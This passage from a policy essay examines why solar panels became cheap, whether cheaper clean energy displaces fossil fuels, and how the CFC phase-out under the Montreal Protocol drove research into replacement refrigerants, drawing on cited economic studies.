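The extra demand pushed up panel prices between 2005 and 2007, when purified silicon ran short. Nemet roughly estimates that more expensive materials caused half of the increase. The rest probably came from subsidised buyers who were willing to pay more. Money for purchases can therefore become profit for suppliers if it arrives faster than factories can expand.

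Silicon producers responded to the shortage by rapidly expanding capacity. Meanwhile, Chinese entrepreneurs, almost all of whom had trained in Australia, were building panel factories on a scale nobody had tried before. In a set of slides, Nemet (2019) describes the Chinese industry as scrappy start-ups until 2008. In this account, state support arrived in 2009 and 2010, followed by a period of competition and automation. A typical plant could make 13 megawatts of panels a year in 2001 and 1,000 megawatts in 2012, when the cost reached $1.08 per watt. From 2013, China was also the largest market.

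Other governments were also still subsidizing solar power. In the United States, federal solar subsidies came to $5.3 billion in the 2013 fiscal year, a third of all federal subsidies for electricity (Gerarden 2022, *Demanding Innovation*).

*Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026) reported that in September 2026 panels sold for about $0.11 per watt in China, $0.14 to $0.25 in India and $0.30 in the United States. Some of the recent fall in prices may reflect a glut more than cheaper production. According to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*, prices dropped sharply between 2022 and 2025 and then levelled off, and China's solar industry association has announced plans to cut output.

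A panel is also only part of a solar farm, which needs land, wiring, labour and loans. The better measure of the performance gap is the cost of the electricity, including construction and finance. For new solar farms in 2025, this was $44 per megawatt-hour, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). More than 90% of that year's large new renewable projects produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant could have. These figures don't measure whether fossil fuel use has fallen as a result.

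### What made panels cheaper

The history shows who paid, but not how much each payment achieved. To study this, Kavlak and colleagues wrote an equation for a panel's cost per watt. It adds the costs of silicon, other materials, and factory expenses such as labour, electricity and machinery, then divides the total by the panel's power and by the share of panels that pass inspection. They filled in the equation for 1980, 2001 and 2012.

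The savings from each change are hard to separate because everything changed at once and the savings overlap. For example, a more efficient panel saves more money when silicon is expensive. Kavlak and colleagues therefore valued each change at an average of the costs at the beginning and end of the period. Efficiency, the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity, rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. The averaged cost for those years is about $12.30 per watt, and multiplying it by ln(13/8), or 0.49, gives a saving of about $6 per watt, which is 24% of the total fall of $25.

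| Change | Share of the cost fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the cost fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient panels | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per panel | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers (the slices of silicon in a panel) | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Fewer rejects | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% |

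They then assigned each change to a cause. Over the whole period, research and development accounted for 59% of the fall in cost, and economies of scale from bigger plants accounted for 22%. Learning by doing, which they define as small improvements from routine production, accounted for only 7%, so the name "learning curve" is misleading for solar panels.

These shares depend on how the equation treats factory size. Nemet had earlier attributed 46% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, while Kavlak and colleagues attributed only 8% to them. Nemet assumed that every cost shrinks as factories grow. Kavlak and colleagues assumed this only for costs other than materials, based on a 1997 industry study. Both found that learning by doing was minor.

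### Which way causation runs

A learning curve plots cost against cumulative output, but it doesn't show whether output lowered the cost. Between 1976 and 2019, the price of solar panels fell by about 12% a year while cumulative capacity grew by about 40% a year. The curve would look the same if something else, such as steady progress in making computer chips, had cut the price by 12% a year. Gerarden cites the economist William Nordhaus for this objection. Lower prices also increase sales. Gerarden estimates that a 1% cut in the price of panels raises sales by 1.3% to 2.5%, depending on the country.

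Some of the changes in Kavlak and colleagues' accounting depended on buyers. A company builds a factory for 1,000 megawatts a year only if it expects to sell roughly that much. Other changes needed no solar customers. Until the mid-2000s the industry relied largely on silicon that chip makers had rejected, and it adopted wire saws from the tyre industry. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that at most 23% of the fall in cost came from outside the solar industry.

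They credit about 60% of the fall to policies that enlarged the market. This figure combines the effects of economies of scale, learning by doing and half of the research. They assume that companies did half of the research and that it was as productive as the public half. If company research achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the share would be about a third. The 60% may still be too high, because they credit policy with everything companies did in response to demand, including demand from calculator makers and other unsubsidized customers.

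The distinction matters to anyone planning to lower the cost of a safer rival through purchases. If, for illustration, purchases caused only 60% of the slope b and the rest came from outside progress that has now stopped, each doubling would cut the cost by 12.5%. A rival that costs twice as much as the dangerous technology would then need a 36-fold rise in output to match its cost, and the bill would be 7.2 × c × X₀, more than three times the original estimate.

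### Would the market have done it anyway?

Sceptics of subsidies can argue that solar panels might have become cheap without government help. Panels had paying customers from the start, including the makers of satellites and calculators, and the chip industry was improving silicon for its own reasons.

Gerarden tested this with a model of 15 manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Together they made about 70% of the world's conventional panels. He first estimated how subsidies affected sales. In Japan, for example, sales jumped after the government introduced a feed-in tariff following the Fukushima nuclear disaster, and fell when it cut the tariff in 2015, even though panels were getting cheaper. He then estimated how much companies would invest in more efficient panels at different levels of demand, and ran the model without subsidies.

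Without subsidies, sales over those six years would have been 51% lower even if costs had fallen as they did. But companies with fewer customers would also have invested less. Allowing for that, Gerarden estimated that sales would have been 78% lower and the price would have fallen only about a third as far.

The first of these results is much firmer than the second. The model covers only improvements in efficiency, which explain between 3% and 32% of the fall in costs. To get the larger effect, Gerarden assumed that all other savings respond to demand in the same proportion, and he calls the result "somewhat speculative". Innovation more than doubles the estimated economic benefits of the subsidies under that assumption, but adds only 4% if efficiency alone responds. The growth in factory size is a reason to think that other savings did respond, though perhaps not in equal proportion.

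There is also a good theoretical reason why markets would have been slow. Whoever buys an expensive panel helps to make the next one cheaper, but other people get most of the benefit. Gerarden finds that German subsidies led manufacturers to innovate, and that 86% of the resulting extra solar capacity was outside Germany. Companies also benefit from each other's experience. *Unconventional Industrial Policy in the US Residential Solar Industry* studies Californian solar installers and attributes the vast majority of their cost reductions to the experience of their rivals. A firm therefore has little reason to sell at a loss to bring costs down if it can't keep the savings.

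Unsubsidised markets would probably have made solar power cheap eventually, but much later. Cumulative output takes about 21 years to rise 1,280-fold at the 40% annual growth that solar power achieved, but 51 years at 15% growth. Nemet points out that solar power took six decades to become cheap even with the subsidies, and he thinks governments could have shortened this considerably.

Purchases can also cause lock-in within the safer technology, because buyers choose the cheapest panel available, which is usually the type with the longest production history. Crystalline silicon has dominated for decades, although Nemet notes that thin-film panels use less raw material and are better suited to mass production. *The Impact of China’s Production Surge on Innovation in the Global Solar* (2020), from the American think tank ITIF, argues that Chinese subsidies lowered prices but held back promising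 alternatives. Kavlak and colleagues recommend public research on other materials alongside any support for sales, in case silicon cannot be improved much further.

### Fast and slow learners

Solar panels have several features that make their cost more likely to fall quickly as production grows. The most important is probably that they are small and identical. Nemet's book *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* points out that the largest solar installations are a billion times the size of the smallest, so the same product could power a calculator and later a city. IRENA counted more than 500 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2025, which is over a billion panels at 500 watts each. A manufacturer can try a new process on one production line, measure the result within weeks and lose only a batch if it fails.

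Having many manufacturers who could copy one another also helped. Panels are easy to compare, because electricity from one is as good as electricity from another and anyone with the right instruments can check a panel's efficiency, so manufacturers had to compete on price.

Nuclear reactors have almost none of these features. A large one supplies about a gigawatt and takes many years to build. The world has built only several hundred for electricity, and doubling that number would take decades. Builders adapt each plant to its site, and a mistake can harm people far away, so regulators have to approve changes that a panel maker could just try. In the United States and France, later reactors often cost more per unit of capacity than earlier ones. The exponent b is then negative, and every purchase widens the gap it was meant to close. Experience can still favour one reactor design over another,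 as in Cowan's history of light water, even while all the designs become more expensive.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, since safety rules and public opposition also raised the cost of reactors. But other technologies fit the pattern. Batteries consist of small, identical cells, and Dardour and colleagues report that the installed cost of large battery systems fell by almost 30% in 2025, to about 95% below its 2010 level. Hydropower and geothermal plants, which engineers must design for a particular river or rock formation, became more expensive that year, according to Balkan Green Energy News (2026), although one year's prices are weak evidence. Nemet thinks small nuclear reactors could follow solar power's path, helped by modular scale and learning by doing, among other things.

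A funder who is unsure how fast a rival technology's cost will fall can find out fairly cheaply. If the cost starts at ten times the target and falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, the first three doublings account for less than 7% of the total bill. If the cost has roughly halved after those three doublings, the rival is on the faster curve. If it has fallen by only about a quarter, the table above shows the price of continuing.

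## Whether a cheap safer technology drives out the dangerous one

When solar power gets cheaper, some customers switch to it from coal power. But energy as a whole also gets cheaper, so people use more of it by cooling more rooms, driving further and building more data centres. Coal can supply part of that extra demand. Coal use therefore falls only if coal loses more business to solar power than it gains from the extra demand.

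### When a lower clean price reduces dirty use

*The Macroeconomics of Clean Energy Subsidies* (Casey, Jeon and Traeger, 2023) derives the condition from a model of an economy that makes goods from labour, clean energy and dirty energy. A subsidy for clean energy reduces emissions if and only if it lowers the marginal product of dirty energy, meaning the value of what a company can make with one more unit of it. Companies buy coal power until another unit is worth no more than its price. If cheap solar power makes that unit less useful, they buy less. But cheap solar power could also make it more useful. For example, it might lead a company to build an aluminium smelter that runs on solar power by day but has to run on coal power at night.

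Under standard assumptions, the effect depends on three numbers. The first, s, is clean energy's share of all spending on energy. The second, ε, is the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy. The third, η, is the elasticity of total demand, the percentage by which people use more energy when its average price falls by 1%. If the price of clean energy falls by 1%, the use of dirty energy falls by

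s × (ε − η) percent

So a cheaper rival displaces dirty energy if ε is larger than η, and increases its use if ε is smaller.

Suppose the clean share is 10%, the elasticity of substitution is 2 and the elasticity of total demand is 0.5. A 10% cut in the clean price lowers the average price of energy by about 1%. Dirty energy is then 1% more expensive relative to the average, so switching to clean energy cuts its use by 2%. But the lower average price also raises total demand by 0.5%, so dirty use falls by about 1.5% overall.

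If a tax instead raises the dirty price by 10%, the average price rises by 9%. Dirty energy is again about 1% more expensive than the average, so it loses the same 2% to its rival. But total demand now shrinks by 4.5%, and dirty use falls by about 6.5%. Customers switch to clean energy to the same extent under both policies, so the tax does better only because people also use less energy.

| Clean share of energy spending | Fall in dirty use after a 10% cut in the clean price | Fall in dirty use after a 10% rise in the dirty price |
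|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 13.5% | 18.5% |

The tax always outperforms the price cut by five percentage points, which is the effect of making all energy 10% more expensive. That makes the tax more than four times as effective as the price cut when the rival is small, but less than twice as effective when the rival has half the market. Restriction therefore has its greatest relative advantage early on, when the rival has few customers and its price hardly affects the average energy price.

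These figures are approximations for small price changes, but the price of solar panels has fallen by more than 99%. With the same elasticities and a clean share that starts at 10%, a 50% fall in the clean price would cut dirty use by about 13%. A 90% fall would cut it by about 62%, even as total energy use rose by 38%. A cheap enough rival can therefore displace most of the dirty technology without a tax. This assumes that the elasticity of substitution stays at 2 as solar power grows, which depends on having enough storage.

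### Estimates for the United States

The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered clean technology subsidies, originally estimated at about $370 billion, without putting a price on carbon (Driesen and Popp 2025, *The Law and Economics of Subsidies*).

Casey and colleagues simulated a permanent 20% subsidy for clean energy, roughly what the act offered. They estimated the elasticity of total energy demand at about 1.09. Many climate models use an elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy of about 1, and with a value of 0.95 the subsidy raised American emissions by 1.6%. Other research suggests a value closer to 2, and with 1.85 the subsidy cut emissions by 6.6%. With that same value, the best constant tax on dirty energy, 44%, cut emissions by 40%. Under the tax, people used 20% less energy and consumed about 0.75% less overall, but it was still much the better policy in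 the model once the damage from carbon was included.

The claim that subsidies could increase emissions is the weakest part of the analysis. It depends on an elasticity that economists have not measured well, and in a later revision Casey and colleagues claim the result only for "some commonly used parameter values". The Electric Power Research Institute's detailed model of the US energy system predicted that the act would cut emissions by 6% to 11%, but it held demand for energy services fixed and so left out part of the effect that works against the subsidy. The tax's large advantage is better supported, since it appears even with the higher elasticity. The simulation may even overstate the subsidy's benefits, because its parameters imply that clean energy starts with about 40% of energy spending, which looks high for a country that still runs mostly on fossil fuels.

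A steep learning curve amplifies the effect of cheaper solar power on coal use, but it doesn't change whether coal use falls or rises.

Much of a tax's advantage comes from lower demand, which a government could also try to achieve with a second subsidy. *Technology Choice, Energy Efficiency, and Second-Best Climate Policy* (Zhao, 2024) models an economy in which people can pay more for equipment that uses less energy, such as an efficient air conditioner. They do so only if energy is expensive, and a subsidy for green energy lowers its price. The best green subsidy alone reduced cumulative emissions by 1.0% by the end of the century, compared with 13.6% for the best carbon tax. Adding a subsidy for efficient equipment raised the reduction to 12.3%. In theory, then, promoting the safer technology can come close to restricting the dangerous one, but only if the government also subsidises equipment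 that reduces demand for both. The model assumes that the government can identify and reward the right equipment throughout the economy, which is harder than taxing coal.

### How much fossil fuel clean energy has displaced

For a long time, clean energy displaced little fossil energy. York (2012), in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, compared most of the world's countries from 1960 to 2009, allowing for differences in income. Each additional kilowatt-hour of clean electricity was associated with a reduction of only 0.089 kilowatt-hours of fossil electricity, compared with the one kilowatt-hour expected under full replacement. For all energy, including fuel for transport and heating, each clean unit displaced between 0.13 and 0.22 fossil units, depending on how he allowed for demand.

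These estimates probably understate how much fossil fuel clean energy displaced. If a country's demand grows quickly for reasons that income does not capture, it may build dams and coal plants at the same time. The statistics then show little displacement, even if the country would have built another coal plant in place of each dam. Nuclear power and dams also dominated clean electricity in those years. York found no displacement by other renewables but noted that there was too little of them to judge. Results from later data vary widely. *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?* covers 146 countries up to 2021 and still finds only partial displacement, while some estimates based on year-to-year changes suggest that wind and solar power replaced coal and oil in electricity almost one for one.

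World electricity totals now look quite different from those York studied. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), generation from clean sources grew by 887 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2025, while demand grew by 849 TWh. Fossil generation therefore fell by 38 TWh, or 0.2%. It fell in both China and India in the same year for the first time this century. Lempriere reports that Ember attributes earlier falls to economic crises or other one-off events, and considers the 2025 fall the first to result from the growth of clean power.

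The 0.2% fall understates how much fossil generation clean power displaced. If clean generation had not grown, fossil plants would have met most of the 849 TWh of new demand, but probably not all of it, because electricity would have been more expensive and people would have used less. But warming depends on total emissions, and a year of record solar growth did little more than stop them from rising.

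Renewables may not meet all the growth in electricity demand over the next few years. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects demand to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026). It expects renewable generation to grow by more than 8% in 2026. Renewables supply about a third of electricity, so growth of 8% would add only about 2.7% to the total, and other sources would have to meet the rest of the new demand.

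Clean energy is not yet growing fast enough to meet all of the growth in energy demand. Total supply rose by 1.7% in 2025 and energy-related emissions by 1.1%, according to the Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026). Every major source reached a record. DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) lists the increases in exajoules, a unit equal to about 278 TWh: renewables grew by 3.3, oil by 2.5, gas by 2.4, coal by 1.1, nuclear by 0.4 and hydropower by 0.1. By these figures, fossil fuels supplied about 60% of the growth. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* gives almost the opposite split, with renewables and nuclear meeting nearly 60%, but it also shows that fossil fuel use rose.

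Such totals overstate the importance of fossil fuels because they include the heat that engines and power stations waste. One unit of solar electricity can do the work of two or three units of coal. But no conversion is needed to see that fossil fuel use has risen. Over a decade in which wind and solar power expanded fivefold, coal use grew by 6%, oil by 9% and gas by 21%, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026). Cheap solar panels do little to displace petrol or the coal in a blast furnace until people also buy electric cars and steelmakers change their process.

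In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projected that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels would fall by 0.4% that year, partly because the conflict with Iran had made oil scarce and expensive. Coal emissions were still expected to rise by 0.6%. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles met about two thirds of the growth in energy demand, which the project's researchers judged too little for a lasting decline in emissions. Growth in clean power exceeded growth in electricity demand in 2025, but by late 2026 clean sources were still not meeting all the growth in total energy demand.

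### Britain's exit from coal

Britain got much further than the world as a whole. It burned coal for about two fifths of its electricity in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in September 2024. It promoted renewables and restricted coal at the same time, but the main changes came at different moments, which helps to separate their effects. In 2013 the government began to tax the carbon in power stations' fuel, in addition to the price that they already paid for European emission permits. It almost doubled the rate in April 2015, to about £18 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Official statistics show these shares of the United Kingdom's electricity:

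| Year | Coal | Gas | Renewables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39% | 28% | 11% |
| 2015 | 22% | 29% | 25% |
| 2016 | 9% | 42% | 25% |
| 2020 | 2% | 36% | 43% |

The tax had its clearest effect between 2015 and 2016, when coal's share fell by 13 percentage points and gas's share rose by 13. The share of renewables did not change, so new wind and solar farms cannot explain coal's fall. A coal plant emits about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a gas plant about 0.4, so a tax of £18 per tonne added about £16 per megawatt-hour to the cost of coal power and £7 to the cost of gas power. The £9 difference helped make idle gas plants cheaper to run than coal plants. Gas itself also became cheaper in the same period, so the tax does not explain the whole switch.

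Renewables account for more of coal's decline before 2015, when their share rose 14 points and coal's fell 17. European pollution rules also forced several old coal plants to close in those years. After 2016 renewables gained another 18 points, displacing both coal and gas. These renewables were not yet cheap, and consumers subsidised them through their electricity bills.

Each policy also made the other more effective. When the wind blows, grid operators turn off the plants that are most expensive to run. Without the tax, these would often have been gas plants, so the wind farms would have displaced gas while coal kept burning. The tax made coal plants more expensive to run than gas plants, so they were turned off first. Without the wind and solar farms, Britain would have needed even more gas to replace the coal.

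Britain is only one country, and it had spare gas plants and flat demand for electricity. A tax of the same size would do less where coal is the only large source of power. But more general research supports the same conclusion. Zhao cites a 2021 study by Gugler, Haxhimusa and Liebensteiner that found renewable subsidies less effective than carbon prices.

### The danger of an intermediate option

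Gas replaced most of the coal that Britain gave up in 2016. It emits less carbon dioxide than coal and is less harmful, but it is more harmful than solar power. The United States made a similar switch on a larger scale, without a national carbon tax, after companies learned to extract gas from shale, which had previously been too expensive. Shale gas production rose more than twelvefold between 2007 and 2018, and gas overtook coal as the country's main fuel for electricity.

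*Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, in the short run, cheap gas cut the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of American electricity by 11.5%. Emissions fell by only about 4.5%, because electricity became cheaper and people used more of it. These figures imply that electricity use rose by about 8%, which cancelled more than half of the gain.

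In the long run, cheap gas affects emissions by changing research. As in the earlier model by Acemoglu and colleagues, inventors favor technologies with larger markets, and cheap gas shrank the market for renewable power. Renewable energy's share of American patent applications fell from 1.9% in 2009 to 0.8% in 2016. American inventors filed 2,955 green energy patents in the United States in 2009, 1,755 in 2013 and 860 in 2016. In the model, the harm from this lost research eventually outweighs the early benefit, and by 2100 the electricity sector emits 30% to 35% more than it would have without the shale boom.

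Green patenting did fall relative to fossil-fuel patenting, but cheap gas is only one possible explanation. Acemoglu and colleagues tested it with data on gas prices and patents in 32 countries from 1978 to 2016. However, the same fall occurred in France and Germany, which do not extract shale gas. The researchers reply that European inventors sell to American customers and that gas became easier to obtain in Europe too. Another likely cause is the surge in cheap Chinese solar panels in the same years, which drove many Western manufacturers out of business. If that was the main cause, the fall in patents would partly reflect solar power's success. The estimate for 2100 is therefore much less certain than the early fall in emissions.

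Whether the damage is permanent depends on policy. If American support for clean energy stays at its 2006–2020 level, the model economy falls into what Acemoglu and colleagues call a fossil-fuel trap, in which research stays with fossil fuels and the economy never switches to clean power. Without the shale boom, it would have switched. If the Inflation Reduction Act's subsidies are permanent, the economy escapes the trap but switches much later than it would have without the boom.

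Congress had intended the subsidies to continue until 2032 or 2035, according to Heatmap News, but in 2025 it passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which ends the tax credits for new wind and solar farms years early. The federal government also offered such credits between 2006 and 2020, so its support for these two technologies is falling below the level at which the model predicts a trap. The United States isn't necessarily in a trap, though, because states have their own policies and American companies can buy panels and batteries that became cheap through research and production elsewhere.

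The early benefit of gas is also easily reversed. American coal generation rose by 13% in 2025, according to the Energy Institute, and the Global Carbon Project attributes the jump in coal emissions to expensive gas and cold weather. The coal plants that survived the shale boom were still available when gas prices rose.

An intermediate option can still be useful. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the shale boom could have made Americans considerably better off if the government had combined it with larger subsidies for green technology and higher carbon taxes. Gas could then have replaced coal while research on clean power continued. But a cheap intermediate option gains supporters among the people who save money on it. Davis (2026) estimates in *How Much Has Shale Gas Saved U.S. Consumers?* that American gas customers saved between $3.1 trillion and $4.3 trillion from 2007 to 2025, or at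 least $164 billion a year. A politician who wants to restrict gas later has to ask voters and companies to give up some of those savings.

### Subsidies first, restrictions later

Taxes on energy are unpopular. Zhao cites a survey in which 42% of Americans would not pay even one extra dollar a month for electricity to fight climate change. Many governments therefore start with subsidies and postpone restrictions, hoping these will be easier to introduce once the safer technology is cheap and has an industry behind it.

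Peng's *What About Emissions?* describes simulations of this sequence for the United States. Steady subsidies alone cut carbon dioxide emissions from energy by 32% between 2015 and 2030. After that, each additional dollar of subsidy cuts emissions by less, and subsidies alone do not bring emissions close to zero by the middle of the century. The remaining cuts require a carbon price, which has to be higher the later it starts. The benchmark is a policy that relies on a carbon price from the beginning and cuts emissions by 80% by 2050.

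| First stage | Carbon price needed in 2050, compared with no delay |
|---|---|
| Steady subsidies for 10 years | 11% higher |
| Steady subsidies for 20 years | up to 40% higher |
| Intermittent subsidies and a late carbon price | 67% higher |

A decade of subsidies is therefore an affordable way to begin, if it makes the carbon price politically possible. Subsidies that stop and start, the case most like recent American policy, do worst. They cut emissions by only 24% by 2030, because investors cannot rely on them, and leave more of the cuts to a carbon price that may never come. Peng interprets the repeal of the American subsidies as the failure of an unfinished sequence, and does not conclude that subsidies fail in general.

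The simulations show the effects of delay, but not whether subsidies change anybody's vote. In Peng's simulations, subsidies leave oil and gas use high in much of the economy, so the companies that would fight a carbon price still have their customers and profits when the second stage is due. This casts doubt on the hope that a growing clean industry will weaken its opponents.

The first stage is more likely to build support for the second if the new industry itself gains from restriction. California already required electricity companies to buy renewable power when it passed a law in 2006 to limit its greenhouse gas emissions. In 2010 two oil refiners, Valero and Tesoro, paid for much of a campaign to suspend the law by referendum. Investors in clean technology helped fund the other side because the limits protected the market for their products, and voters kept the law by about 62% to 38%.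 Environmental groups and wealthy donors also opposed the suspension, so the result wasn't due to the investors alone.

The Inflation Reduction Act gave the companies it subsidized less reason to want a restriction. Solar developers and battery makers earned tax credits whether or not anyone burned less coal, and they had to defend those credits whenever Congress looked for savings. Much of the new investment went to Republican districts, but only two House Republicans voted against the final bill that cut the subsidies. Nuclear and geothermal power kept their credits longer than wind and solar did. Each industry had its own credit to protect, and the act included no carbon price that they could all have defended together.

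Peng recommends planning both stages from the start and using the first to build a coalition for the second. For example, a legislature could pass the subsidy and a later carbon price in the same law, so that companies build their factories expecting both. A later legislature could still repeal the carbon price, but it would face opposition from companies that had invested because they expected it.

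## Refrigerants: substitutes called forth by a phase-out

Governments mostly promoted solar power first and left restrictions on fossil fuels for later, but with refrigerants the restrictions came first. In 1987 governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases inside most refrigerators and air conditioners. For many uses nobody could yet sell good replacements, and chemical companies developed them afterwards.

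CFCs themselves began as a safer rival. Household refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks of these toxic gases killed people in their homes. In 1928 chemists working for General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, found that CFCs could do the same job. In 1930 Thomas Midgley, who led the work, inhaled some of the new gas and blew out a candle with it to show an audience that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. According to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023), CFCs were also cheap, efficient and non-corrosive, so their use spread to insulating foam, spray cans, fire protection and the cleaning of microchips.

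Their stability also made them dangerous. A CFC molecule contains only carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks it down. Over several years it drifts up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom (Cl). Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction turns ozone (O₃) into ordinary oxygen. The second frees the chlorine to attack more ozone, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts. Midgley's demonstration could not have revealed this harm. It appeared only after wide use, like the harms in Gans's model, and no one suspected it for more than forty years.

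### From the first warning to the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs might be destroying ozone. The United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries soon banned them in spray cans. This was easy, because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants already existed and cost no more. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams was harder, because it required a new chemical.

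Chemists knew to look for substitutes among molecules similar to CFCs but with less chlorine. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen, for example, gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC), and replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC). Chemists had patented such molecules in the 1930s, and companies already made HCFC-22 on a large scale. But companies had no cheap way to make most of the others in bulk, knew too little about their toxicity and had no equipment that could run on them.

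Several manufacturers began working on these problems in the late 1970s and gave up around 1981. They expected the replacements to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. American industry had just blocked a proposal by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to freeze the remaining uses of CFCs, and the new administration disliked regulation. Nobody would have bought the replacements at that price without an expected limit on CFCs.

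In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". The following year DuPont, the largest CFC maker, said it could have replacements ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998.

The outcome was uncertain until the end. Dugoua follows the account of the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, who recalled that President Reagan unexpectedly overruled members of his own administration. Reagan had had skin cancers removed. Britain, the main European opponent, had just handed over the presidency of the European Community. If these chance events decided the outcome, the agreement did not depend on progress in the laboratories.

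### What the limits did to research

To test whether the treaty caused new research, Dugoua counted the American patents and scientific articles that mention any of 14 candidate replacements. She took twelve from a December 1988 study of how such chemicals behave in the environment, and two from histories of the period. A search of about 2.6 million patents and 1.8 million articles found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.

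The counts were flat until 1987 and then rose steeply. Chemical research might have grown in those years anyway, so she compared the CFC replacements with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with the ozone layer. For her main estimate, she picked the 28 pollutants whose trend before 1987 was closest to that of the replacements, and measured how much more the replacements' counts rose afterward.

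In a second test, she treated all 14 replacements as one substance, so that each document counted once. She compared this group with a weighted combination of pollutants that matched its history before the treaty.

| Comparison | Extra patents per year, 1988–1992 | Extra articles per year, 1988–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Each replacement against 28 similar pollutants | 21 per replacement (about 400% more) | 13 per replacement (over 500% more) |
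| All 14 together against a weighted blend | 84 in total (135% more) | 49 in total (about 180% more) |

The second row gives the more cautious estimate of new research, because about 40% of the patents name more than one replacement and the first method counts those patents several times. Even by the lower estimate, patenting more than doubled, and the increase was statistically clear by 1989. Patents mentioning HFC-134a, which became the standard gas for refrigerators and car air conditioners, rose from about one a year to about thirty.

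The treaty also drew new firms into the field. Of the 566 firms that patented in it after 1987, 87% had never done so before, although the other 13% filed 57% of the patents. Dugoua knows of no programme that subsidised research on CFC replacements. Restriction alone appears to have redirected the research, whereas solar power needed decades of public money.

Patenting rose only modestly for the size of the threat. According to a 1983 estimate, merely capping CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500% to 1,000%. Based on that estimate, each 1% rise in the expected price led to 0.14% to 0.27% more patents. Aghion and colleagues found that a 1% rise in fuel prices led to close to 1% more clean-car patents.

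Dugoua's estimate covers everything that followed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, including stricter amendments in 1990 and 1992 and the national laws that put them into effect. It also covers the period after March 1988, when researchers established that CFCs had caused the ozone hole. To test whether worried consumers explained the rise in patents, she looked at six replacements with purely industrial uses, such as large chillers. Patents rose sharply for almost all of them too. Consumer pressure is therefore an unlikely explanation, but companies could also have concluded from the science that bans were coming with or without this treaty. The study is strong evidence that expected limits drive research, but weaker evidence that the Protocol itself was necessary.

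### Did DuPont already have the replacements?

The phase-out led to the substitutes, but a popular account reverses cause and effect. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that the agreement was largely in the interest of American manufacturers, which had already started to move to safe alternatives. The *New York Times* had said in 2002 that substitutes were readily available. If this account were right, innovation would have made the restriction possible, and governments should wait for a good rival before they restrict anything.

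Dugoua reasoned that if companies had already finished replacements, they would have rushed to patent them once the treaty created a market, because several competitors were working on the same molecules. But monthly patent counts rose only gradually after September 1987. DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, applied for most of their patents after 1989. Secrecy would also have been difficult, because proving that a replacement worked required testing it with customers, such as the electronics firms that cleaned circuit boards with CFCs.

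One of her findings fits the popular account better. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start. Patents also don't record some useful knowledge, such as what a factory would cost to build.

The substitute molecules existed in 1987, but most of the products still had to be developed. HFC-134a does not mix with the mineral oil that lubricated CFC compressors, so the industry needed new oils. Patents on lubricants were rare in this field before 1987 and became important afterwards.

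DuPont could accept limits on CFCs before it had substitutes ready. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, although the company supplied half of the American market. Limits that bound every producer would not put DuPont at a disadvantage, and the substitutes would sell at higher prices. In March 1988, days after the finding about the ozone hole, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

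The first treaty was modest partly because the final cuts still looked expensive. The economist Scott Barrett argued in 1994 that many countries will join an environmental agreement only if it requires little more than they would do anyway. Dugoua accepts that the 1987 targets were modest, but she points out that Barrett's model keeps the cost of cutting pollution fixed, when in fact the first cuts made later ones cheaper.

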